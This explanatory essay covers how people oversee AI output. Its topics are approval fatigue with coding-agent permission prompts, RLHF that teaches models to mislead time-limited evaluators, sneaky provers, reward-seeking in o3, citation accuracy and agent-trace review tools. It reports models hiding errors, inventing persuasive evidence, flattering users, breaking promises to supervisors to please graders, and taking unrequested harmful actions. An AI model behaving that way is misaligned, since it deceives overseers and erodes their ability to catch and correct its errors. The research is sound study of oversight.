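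Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors by making the AI give a wrong answer in a small share of tasks, ρ, and pay a bonus b for each planted error that the person corrects. The expected reward for effort is then ρ × b × q(e), which does not depend on how often the AI is wrong on its own. If the organisation in the example planted errors in 5% of claims and paid $25 for each one found, checking would earn the reviewer an average of $1 a claim, which just covers the effort. The organisation would spend about $1 a claim on bonuses, plus the expense of preparing the errors, whether the AI's own error rate was 5% or 0.1%.

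Yin and colleagues worked out the scheme in theory and in simulations, where they assumed how people respond to pay. The scheme also requires planted errors that people cannot recognise without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes, which would look natural but might be scarce.

Planted targets also help with the prevalence effect, for a different reason. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. In one part of the experiment, they added 50 displays with known answers and told the students after each one whether they had missed a target. About half the students saw these displays in a block, and the rest saw them scattered among the others. Under both arrangements, students found a larger share of the other targets. Later experiments suggested that the extra displays worked mainly by making targets seem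 more common, and less through the feedback.

When students looked for both Ts and Os, planting mostly one letter mainly helped them find that letter. An organisation that planted wrong dates in reports might therefore make its reviewers better at finding wrong dates but little better at noticing an omitted age restriction. Planting errors may also work no better than having a second person look, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

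Several other remedies have failed in the laboratory. Becker and colleagues report that neither showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at nor splitting each display in two reduced the prevalence effect. Making people wait before they answered did not eliminate it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but prevalence had the stronger effect when the two favoured different targets. Even a well-paid overseer may therefore find rare errors hard to notice.

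### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents provide field data on how people oversee an AI that is usually right. Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It described "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many prompts stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported an approval rate of 97%.

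An approval rate cannot show how well people are checking. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, someone who read every prompt and judged it correctly would approve 99.9% of them. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users had become less careful, that the agent had improved, or that different people were using it.

Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The check-or-accept rule would predict a gap like this. A plan covers many actions at once, so an error in it wastes more work, and a user is more likely to want something changed. A rejected plan was not necessarily dangerous, since the user may have preferred another approach.

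To measure detection directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task in an environment built for the study. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester chose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They stopped the command 143 times (13.6%). They stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

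The drop looks like fatigue, but learning could also cause it. Suppose a tester first expects one prompt in 20 to be dangerous, and gives this guess as much weight as 20 observed prompts. After 50 prompts that all seem safe, the tester should expect about one in 70. Rest would help a tired tester but would not change this estimate. Differences between testers may also explain some of the drop, if those who clicked through fastest were more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt before the dangerous one appeared. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position.

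The test probably understates how well people check commands in their own work. The testers were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a file were deleted, and the rule predicts little checking when an error barely harms the overseer. They also had less reason to know which files mattered. However, people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake might look routine. The 13.6% figure is therefore good evidence that a permission prompt doesn't guarantee a check, but a poor estimate of how often developers would catch a command that threatened their own project.

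Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database. These sessions had already attracted suspicion, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common such actions are overall. Users also may not have read and approved each action, since almost half of active command-line users had created standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off, so many users had decided that the prompts were not worth the interruption.

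Anthropic published these figures while promoting an automated alternative to the prompts, so it had a commercial reason to make manual approval look bad. Its earlier post conceded that for someone who reviews every action carefully, the switch is "arguably a regression". The company designed the tester study and reported its results, and nobody has yet repeated it with developers working on their own projects.

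### Approving more and interrupting more

A separate Anthropic study from February 2026 found that experienced users of Claude Code let the agent act without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. Complacency alone should have made them interrupt less. They may instead have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

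This could be a sensible use of limited effort. A single command often means little by itself, and a user may more easily notice that the agent has misunderstood the task after reading ten steps of its progress. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people look harder at the direction of the work than at its individual steps. Experienced users may also have learned which tasks the agent handles badly, the kind of judgement that Bastani and Cachon want organisations to encourage.

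There are less flattering explanations. People who let an agent run without approval have more opportunity to interrupt it, because those who approve each step can refuse one instead. Experienced users may also give it longer and harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Those who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before they became experienced. An interruption shows that someone was paying attention at that moment, but they may have stopped the agent because it was slow or using the wrong library, not because it was about to do damage.

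The change therefore probably improves oversight of some errors and worsens oversight of others. A user who is watching has many chances to notice a misunderstanding that develops over 20 steps. But a command that deletes a database takes effect at once, so only a check beforehand can prevent the damage, and users have largely stopped making that check. The prevalence effect also applies to watching. Evans and colleagues note that people monitoring displays are more likely to miss events that are infrequent.

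An experimenter could measure how much protection has been lost by showing consenting, experienced developers harmless imitations of dangerous commands in their own projects. Some would be asked to approve each command, and others would watch and interrupt as they normally do. The experimenter would need to count how many of these commands each group stopped in time and, separately, how many gradual misunderstandings it caught, because a group could do well at one and badly at the other.

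## What does a model learn from an overseer who checks little?

When a user approves a bad command, the damage usually stays within one project. If a developer uses that approval to train the next version of the model, the mistake can spread to everything the model does afterwards.

The usual way of training on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its simplest form, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), human annotators rank several outputs from a language model. The developer trains a reward model to predict how people would rank outputs, then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its outputs higher. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the annotators with an automatic test of the answer. Elsewhere, feedback from people or AI judges remains the main method, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges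 in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026).

### Why approval can favour hidden errors

An annotator who looks only briefly rejects outputs with easily spotted errors and approves the rest. A model can therefore earn more approval by making fewer errors, or by making errors that take longer to find.

The earlier figures for the reviewer with the 40-claim report suggest how strong the second incentive could be. With 5% of claims wrong, that reviewer caught 73% of the errors when checks averaged one minute and 17% when they averaged ten. If the two cases were two equally accurate AI systems, the reviewer would reject about 3.6% of the first system's claims and 0.9% of the second's, so a developer who trained on these verdicts would favour the system whose errors are harder to find. If the reviewer still believed the error rate was 5%, the second system could get 21% of its claims wrong before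 the reviewer rejected as many as from the first.

Checks create pressure towards hidden errors when they catch some kinds of error much more often than others. An annotator who approved everything would not create this pressure, because every output would earn the same reward.

Limited checking can also lead overseers to mark down good work. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, notes that annotators who cannot fully follow an answer may rate it poorly even when it is correct. Outsiders can seldom tell how reliable the ratings used to train a model were. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found most major RLHF papers do not report how much their annotators agreed with each other.

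### More convincing, but hardly more accurate

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration with human evaluators. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The evaluators were 35 freelancers experienced in reading and question-answering and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They earned more for correct judgements.

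For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to build a third reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. They chose two because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

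| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

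The models' true accuracy barely improved. After the first kind of training, evaluators would have done better by tossing a coin.

Evaluators worked at least as long after the model's training as before it, so laziness doesn't explain the result. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and after training they spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In the detection-rate formula, the check rate stayed at 100%, but the chance of catching an error in a checked item fell.

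The outputs had changed in ways that defeated the evaluators' methods. Arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and used more persuasive invented evidence. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which pushed evaluators towards testing the code instead of reading it. Some of these programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

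Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose, and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The experiment is weaker evidence about hurried annotators, because it limited the time of the people who tested the models but not of those whose judgements of similar arguments were used for training. To isolate the effect of hurry, researchers would have to train one model on verdicts that annotators reached quickly and another on verdicts that the same annotators reached slowly. The reading models may also have had little room to improve honestly, since the researchers' summary of the training data lists the question and the answer options as the model's input, but not the passage. The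 programming reward was shallow by design, but it correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

All of these models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A more capable model has more ways to be convincing, but it can also win approval by being right more often, so it is hard to say whether the effect grows or shrinks with capability.

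*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's widely used GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called it "incredibly powerful". The textbook presents this as an example of the misalignment that current RLHF techniques can promote. Flattery is easier to spot than a hidden bug, but it also earns approval without improving the answer.

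Scoring a model's reasoning step by step may not remove the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a failure in which the reward model rates every step of a derivation as plausible, but the derivation as a whole is invalid.

### Training for answers that are easy to check

If training can make errors harder to find, it might also make them easier to find. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this with grade-school mathematics problems. They call a solution legible if people can tell whether it is correct.

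OpenAI's summary *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a model trained only to reach the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones. Training a model against even a perfect test of the final answer can therefore produce solutions that people struggle to check, because the test does not reward readable reasoning.

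The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round of the game had two stages.

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those that fooled it in earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

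In the ideal outcome, the helpful prover always gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them (*completeness*). The verifier also rejects every incorrect solution, whichever prover of the same kind wrote it (*soundness*). No real model achieves either property perfectly, but over several rounds the sneaky prover generally needed more training to fool the verifier.

To see whether people benefited too, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. As the rounds went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's and correct considerably more often. But the training achieved only about half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone, a loss researchers call the "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating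 Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracy as 60% with this training and 80% with training for correctness alone.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler in later rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution correctly made Shawna 9, but then gave five times nine as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Someone who checked only the arithmetic would catch the first error and miss the second. In a small pilot study, people were worse at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected the result.

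A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate but illegible solutions. The method also requires problems with known answers. A reviewer can't supply those for most reports, so the method would help there only if a model trained on problems with known answers also wrote legible reports. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether it would.

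Later work suggests the tax may be avoidable. Kim and Lee trained one model to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. When the solver was wrong, training penalised the translator for being convincing. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and its accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver. A model trained with a version of the original game reached 22.3%. The researchers did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

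*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) adds a reward for the quality of the reasoning to the usual reward for the answer. This made models' reasoning more verifiable and their answers more dependent on it, without reducing accuracy. Debate can also be used for training, by rewarding an opposing model for exposing flaws.

### Learning what the grader wants

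The models in Wen and colleagues' experiment could have become misleading because misleading habits earned more reward, without the models representing their evaluators. A model might instead learn to work out what its grader wants and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking.

It is hard to detect, because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred some feature *f* and another party, such as users or the developer's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents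 reversed these preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is

rate of *f* when the grader prefers it − rate of *f* when the other party prefers it.

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, reports how often the models broke the promise.

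| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. In tests of harmless preferences about coding style, the model also favoured the grader's preference more as training went on, while its choices between other parties' preferences changed comparatively little. That difference makes it less likely that the shift happened only because later versions had learned the documents better. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on software tests raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points on one such preference.

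The grader in these documents was an automated process, and nobody varied how thoroughly it checked. The results therefore do not show that human graders, or hurried ones, make models reward-seeking. They come mostly from short coding tasks, and the rise during training comes from a single run. A model that tracks its grader this closely would probably also respond to a person who approves whatever looks right, but this is an inference. Following the grader can also produce good behaviour, as the late model's 9% shows, at least while the model believes that the grader rewards that behaviour.

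### Errors that adapt to the search

If developers train a model on a reviewer's verdicts, how long the reviewer searches affects how hard later errors are to find, because the errors that survive training are the ones that this reviewer's way of searching tends to miss. Foraging theory, as applied to the reviewer so far, leaves out this effect. It treats errors like berries, and how long a forager searches one patch doesn't change how hard the berries are to find in the next.

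The earlier foraging example, with one minute to reach each source and an hour for the 40 claims, can show how much this would weaken oversight. Suppose training makes errors take twice as long to find, so that *t* minutes of reading catch a share 1 − e^(−t/4) of them instead of 1 − e^(−t/2).

| | Before training | After training, same stay | After training, new best stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in each source | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
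| Errors caught in claims checked | 58% | 35% | 47% |
| All errors caught in an hour | 32% | 19% | 20% |

The reviewer can follow the marginal value theorem perfectly and still recover almost none of the loss. The next round of training would then favour errors that the reviewer doesn't find in 2.5 minutes of checking.

Scent can lose its value in the same way. Wen and colleagues' evaluators often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs. The trained model wrote less of it, so that cue became less useful for finding bad programs. Similarly, if a reviewer learned to distrust reports with vague citations, models might learn to cite precisely but be wrong elsewhere.

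This objection combines two separate literatures, and none of these experiments tested a foraging model. Foraging theory can still describe how a reviewer searches the output of a fixed model, because the errors stay in place while the reviewer reads. It fails when the results of the search feed back into training.

Kirchner and colleagues' game suggests a way to improve on the check-or-accept rule, which counts only today's errors. In the game's theoretical version, the verifier chooses its strategy first, knowing that the prover will then find the best response to it. An overseer in that position would also consider the errors that a way of checking would leave after the model had adapted. If developers train on the verdicts, a slow check that isn't worth the reviewer's time on a single claim may still be worthwhile, because it stops the model from being rewarded for an error that a quicker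 check would miss.

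## Do citations and linked evidence make checking cheaper?

Some of the first language models to cite sources were trained to do so partly to help people check their answers. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) had to collect references as it browsed the web, so that human evaluators could judge its accuracy more easily. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) supported its answers with word-for-word quotes from web pages. GopherCite's developers warned that a claim can have a supporting quote and still be false.

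For the reviewer with 40 claims, a citation reduces the effort of finding the evidence, especially when it links to the table of hospital admissions rather than to the full 60-page evaluation. Reading and judging that evidence takes as much effort as before.

Many citations also give readers little idea of what the source contains. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) examined 1,517 references collected from nine AI chatbots in July 2025. Eight of the nine showed clickable web addresses, and five marked references with numbers. Readers learn nothing about the source from a number, and from a web address they mostly learn who published it. Even a familiar publisher is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the pages chatbots cite tend to come from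 higher-ranked websites than the search results they retrieve, so a well-known name may only reflect the chatbot's tendency to cite well-known sites.

More citations give the overseer more to read. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports an average of 6.5 citations per question for the chatbot Qwen and 52 for Grok. At one minute per citation, checking an average Grok answer would take 52 minutes.

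### Working links and unsupported claims

Chatbots that search the web now rarely invent sources. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* puts the share of invented citations at 1–2%. Chatbots much more often cite a real page that does not support the claim.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. A program extracted each cited sentence and retrieved the linked page. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand to calibrate it. The results for five of the models follow.

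| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The quickest checks are therefore the least useful. A reviewer who opened each of GPT-5.4's links and confirmed that the page was on topic would have accepted about 94% of the citations, although fewer than half supported their claims. This is a particular problem for a satisficer who accepts any source that exists and looks relevant.

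Longer searches made citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The test covered only two models, but it suggests that a report based on more research can take longer to check and also need more checking.

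The support figures are probably too low. The program treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, though the model may have added the citation for only some of them. When the judge was uncertain, it marked the claim as unsupported. Newer models may also cite more accurately.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,649 citations to real sources in AI answers to biomedical questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37% of cases, partly supported it in 47% and did not support it in 16%. A second AI judge put the unsupported share at 11%. The tests used different questions, models and definitions of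 support, so their results can't be combined into a single error rate. But even 94% accuracy leaves 6% of citations unsupported, which is more than the 1–2% that are invented.

A claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it. The reviewer might find the 12% figure in another document, for example, but they would have to search for it, and the citation was supposed to save them that effort.

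### How often people open the sources

People rarely open citations in everyday use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed the browsing of a panel of Google users. They clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above some search results, in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was an overview (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one). Many everyday searches need no checking, so the 1% figure is weak evidence of how people behave when accuracy matters.

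The 12 undergraduates in Ouyang and Narechania's study had more reason to check the references, because the researchers asked them to assess the accuracy of each answer. They still hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some chatbots with poor references.

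In *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), 14 people used ChatGPT and 21 used Google, with its AI summaries switched off, to learn about nutrition for eight days, and kept diaries of how they did it. The ChatGPT users described checking information seven times in 98 entries, and the Google users 31 times in 140. Only three of the seven ChatGPT checks involved another source, two of them by the same person. The other four relied on what users already knew. In three more entries, ChatGPT users said they intended to check something but did not describe doing so.

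This fits Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour's suggestion that a chatbot hides the other patches a user could visit. A Google user already has several sources on the screen, so opening a second takes little effort, while a ChatGPT user has to leave the conversation and start a search. But participants may have made checks they didn't write down. Mittal and colleagues also began with 40 people in each group, and those who kept a diary to the end may not be typical.

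Citations might reduce checking if their presence reassures people who never open them. The high satisfaction in Ouyang and Narechania's study is consistent with this, but the study had no comparison group that saw answers without references. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a more informative experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025). People who saw a list of sources with an AI answer were more confident in their own answers and accepted fewer wrong AI answers, although they opened a source only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that the credibility of the listed sites may have helped more than their contents did.

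The experimenters had vetted those sources for quality, so the added confidence was largely justified. If half of an AI system's citations did not support its claims, a case Kim and colleagues did not test, a similar list would give people unjustified confidence.

### Quick checks that lawyers skip

Court filings that cite invented cases show that people may skip even a quick check. Looking up a case in a legal database takes a minute or two and shows whether it exists. Yet by November 2025, a public list kept by legal researcher Damien Charlotin included more than 500 court cases involving material invented by AI. Some of the filings came from people representing themselves, who may not have known how to check. Like the Delaware cases, the list covers only inventions that someone noticed.

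Under the check-or-accept rule, it is hard to explain such lapses by the effort of checking. Suppose a lawyer expects the penalties and extra work from citing an invented case to be as bad as losing 20 hours, and a two-minute search always reveals whether a case is real. The search is worthwhile if the chance that the case is invented is more than 1 in 600. A lawyer who skips it must either think the chance is lower than that or not be weighing the risk at all. In either case, cutting the search to one minute would probably change little.

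It would make more sense to leave this check entirely to software. Onweller and colleagues' program tested, without a person or a language model, whether every link worked, and software could look up every case in a brief in much the same way. The lawyer could then spend the time on whether each case supports the argument. In the Delaware fee dispute, the corrected brief still misdescribed the cases, and a search for their names would not have revealed that.

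### Putting the evidence beside the claim

People open evidence much more often when it is close at hand and the task calls for it. Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or say that it needed more research, and they could click to open two evidence documents in the same window. 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In the 2024 experiment on medical questions led by Kim, people clicked on links to outside sources about 7% of the time.

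An explanation from the AI seemed to replace some of this reading. When the AI gave only a verdict and a certainty score, 83% of participants opened everything. When it also explained its reasoning, between 55% and 57% did. Explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong.

Most people looked at the evidence when it was beside the claim, a sharp contrast with the earlier click rates, but distance to the evidence was only one of several differences. Participants were paid to check facts, the AI was wrong on half of the claims, and the instructions described the evidence as reasonably reliable. Participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved their judgement.

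Reading effort also depends on the order of the evidence. Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, had a language model rank all the sentences that might bear on a claim. At each step, it chose the sentence that added most to those already chosen, which kept repetition out of the top of the list. Readers worked down the list and stopped when they had seen enough. This has the same effect as sorting titles by relevance in Pirolli and Card's Scatter/Gather example.

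Five people tested this on 100 claims. For comparison, they also used a system that picked a fixed set of sentences.

| | Ranked list | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong decisions | 1% | 3% |
| Could not decide | 5% | 23% |
| Average sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |

Alt and colleagues counted sentences but did not report time saved. Part of the difference in how much people read comes from the design, since readers of the fixed selection could not choose how many sentences they received. Every claim in the test also had enough evidence in the list to settle it. In ordinary work, someone who has read five sentences without finding an answer doesn't know whether the sixth will help or whether the evidence exists.

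Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) explicitly based the interface in *Attribution Gradients* on information foraging. They describe ordinary citations as "low-scent" and replace the single jump from answer to source with a series of small steps. Each step gives the reader some evidence and a better idea of what the next one will show.

1. The reader clicks on a sentence, and the interface splits it into separate claims.
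2. Coloured bars show how many passages in the cited papers support or contradict each claim.
3. The reader opens short excerpts from those passages.
4. Clicking on an excerpt opens the paper at the right place, with the passage highlighted and a note on how it relates to the claim.
5. If the passage relies on another paper, the reader can expand it to see excerpts from that one too.

Fifteen graduate and medical students each spent ten minutes reviewing one claim with this interface and ten minutes reviewing another with a chatbot that answered questions about the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to reflect the evidence. A doctoral student who didn't know which tool they had used graded the rewritten claims, which averaged 4.00 after participants used the interface and 2.87 after they used the chatbot. Participants reported similar effort with both.

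The study shows that people can learn more from sources in the same time and with about the same effort, which in foraging terms is a higher rate of gain. It could not show whether the interface saves time, because every task lasted ten minutes. Participants opened excerpts in the original papers a median of 20 times. The prototype was too slow for everyday use, and the researchers had to find some of the papers by hand. They also tested the interface as a whole, so it is unclear which of the five steps mattered most.

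### Reading the record of an agent's work

An AI agent that acts on the web leaves a record of its steps, called a trace, instead of a list of sources. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in such traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Microsoft's web agent Magentic-UI.

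In the first study, participants used the agent's normal display, a long list of actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

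The second study tested three kinds of summary alongside the full trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. They spent almost nine minutes per task with the checklist, compared with six and a half with the others. The tasks differed between designs, so some of the gap may come from their difficulty.

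People who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still get a price wrong or miss a page, and a summary of the plan leaves out the details that would reveal the error.

In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the trace, so that clicking on a requirement opened the step where the agent had dealt with it. Another interface, *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), discards most of the trace. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 agent runs and found that, on average, only three of the 12 steps in a run were needed to verify the answer. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches. HANSEL opens the important pages as live web pages, with the agent's filters and search terms still in place and the relevant parts highlighted. If the agent searched for flats in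 the wrong town, the user can correct the location on the page and see the right results.

Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL with 14 people on eight tasks. The comparison interface showed the agent's answer and links to its sources, and both interfaces included the full trace. The two experiments had similar results.

| | HANSEL, compared with source links | Linked checklist, compared with the ordinary trace |
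|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 130 seconds, down from 168 | 221 seconds, down from 233 |
| Correct results | 82%, up from 75% | 77%, up from 73% |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 6.1, up from 4.8 | 4.6, up from 4.2 |

HANSEL's time saving was statistically significant, and people also reported less effort, but the times cover only tasks that people got right. The evidence for the linked checklist is weaker. Participants who correctly spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but with so few people the true difference could be zero.

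Neither experiment showed a clear gain in accuracy. With the checklist, correct verdicts rose from 35 to 37 out of 48. When the agent was wrong, people submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Confidence rose more clearly. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, it rose most among people who had missed an error, from 3.6 to 4.8.

Quicker checks could still improve oversight if they led people to check more, but participants in both experiments had to assess every answer, so neither experiment could measure this. The check-or-accept rule suggests what might happen. In the earlier example, a check was worth 2.4 minutes to the reviewer. If checks took as long on average as they did with HANSEL, the reviewer would check 67% of claims instead of 58%. But if the added confidence lowered the reviewer's estimate of the error rate from 5% to 4%, the check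 rate would fall to 59%. A fairly small rise in unearned trust could therefore cancel nearly all of the increase in checking.

The amount of material probably explains much of the difference between these participants and those in Warren and colleagues' study, most of whom opened everything. Two documents chosen for their relevance take a few minutes to read, whereas a trace contains many steps that don't matter, and the error may be an assumption the agent made in passing. Even with the linked checklist, participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study found the amount of material overwhelming.

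### What the excerpts leave out

Each of these interfaces saves effort by showing the overseer only selected evidence, and the selection may be wrong. For example, a highlighted row of admissions figures might leave out the restriction to patients over 65, which an overseer searching the whole evaluation might have found.

Alt and colleagues' comparison provides some evidence on this objection. When the fixed selection left out something important, people mostly realised that they couldn't decide, and they made a wrong decision on only 3% of claims. That is reassuring, but the missing sentences in this test tended to leave an obvious gap. For example, to refute a claim that a New York band made a certain album, a reader needs one sentence naming the band and another saying where it formed. Without the second, the reader knows what is missing. The row of admissions figures, by contrast, looks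 complete without the age restriction.

Omissions can be hard to see. In an early version of *VArify*, the system for checking AI answers about food science, a user asked why spinach was good for gout. The system recognised gout but not spinach, so it never looked spinach up. The only sign was a missing row for spinach in a table of search terms. The researchers concluded that people cannot verify information that is missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge.

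Selection can go wrong at several points. HANSEL missed 14% of the pages that human annotators considered important. Attribution gradients draw only on sources the original answer cited, so if the AI overlooked the studies that disagree with it, the coloured bars will show little or no disagreement. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklist, a requirement received a green tick if the agent's trace recorded it as met, even when it wasn't.

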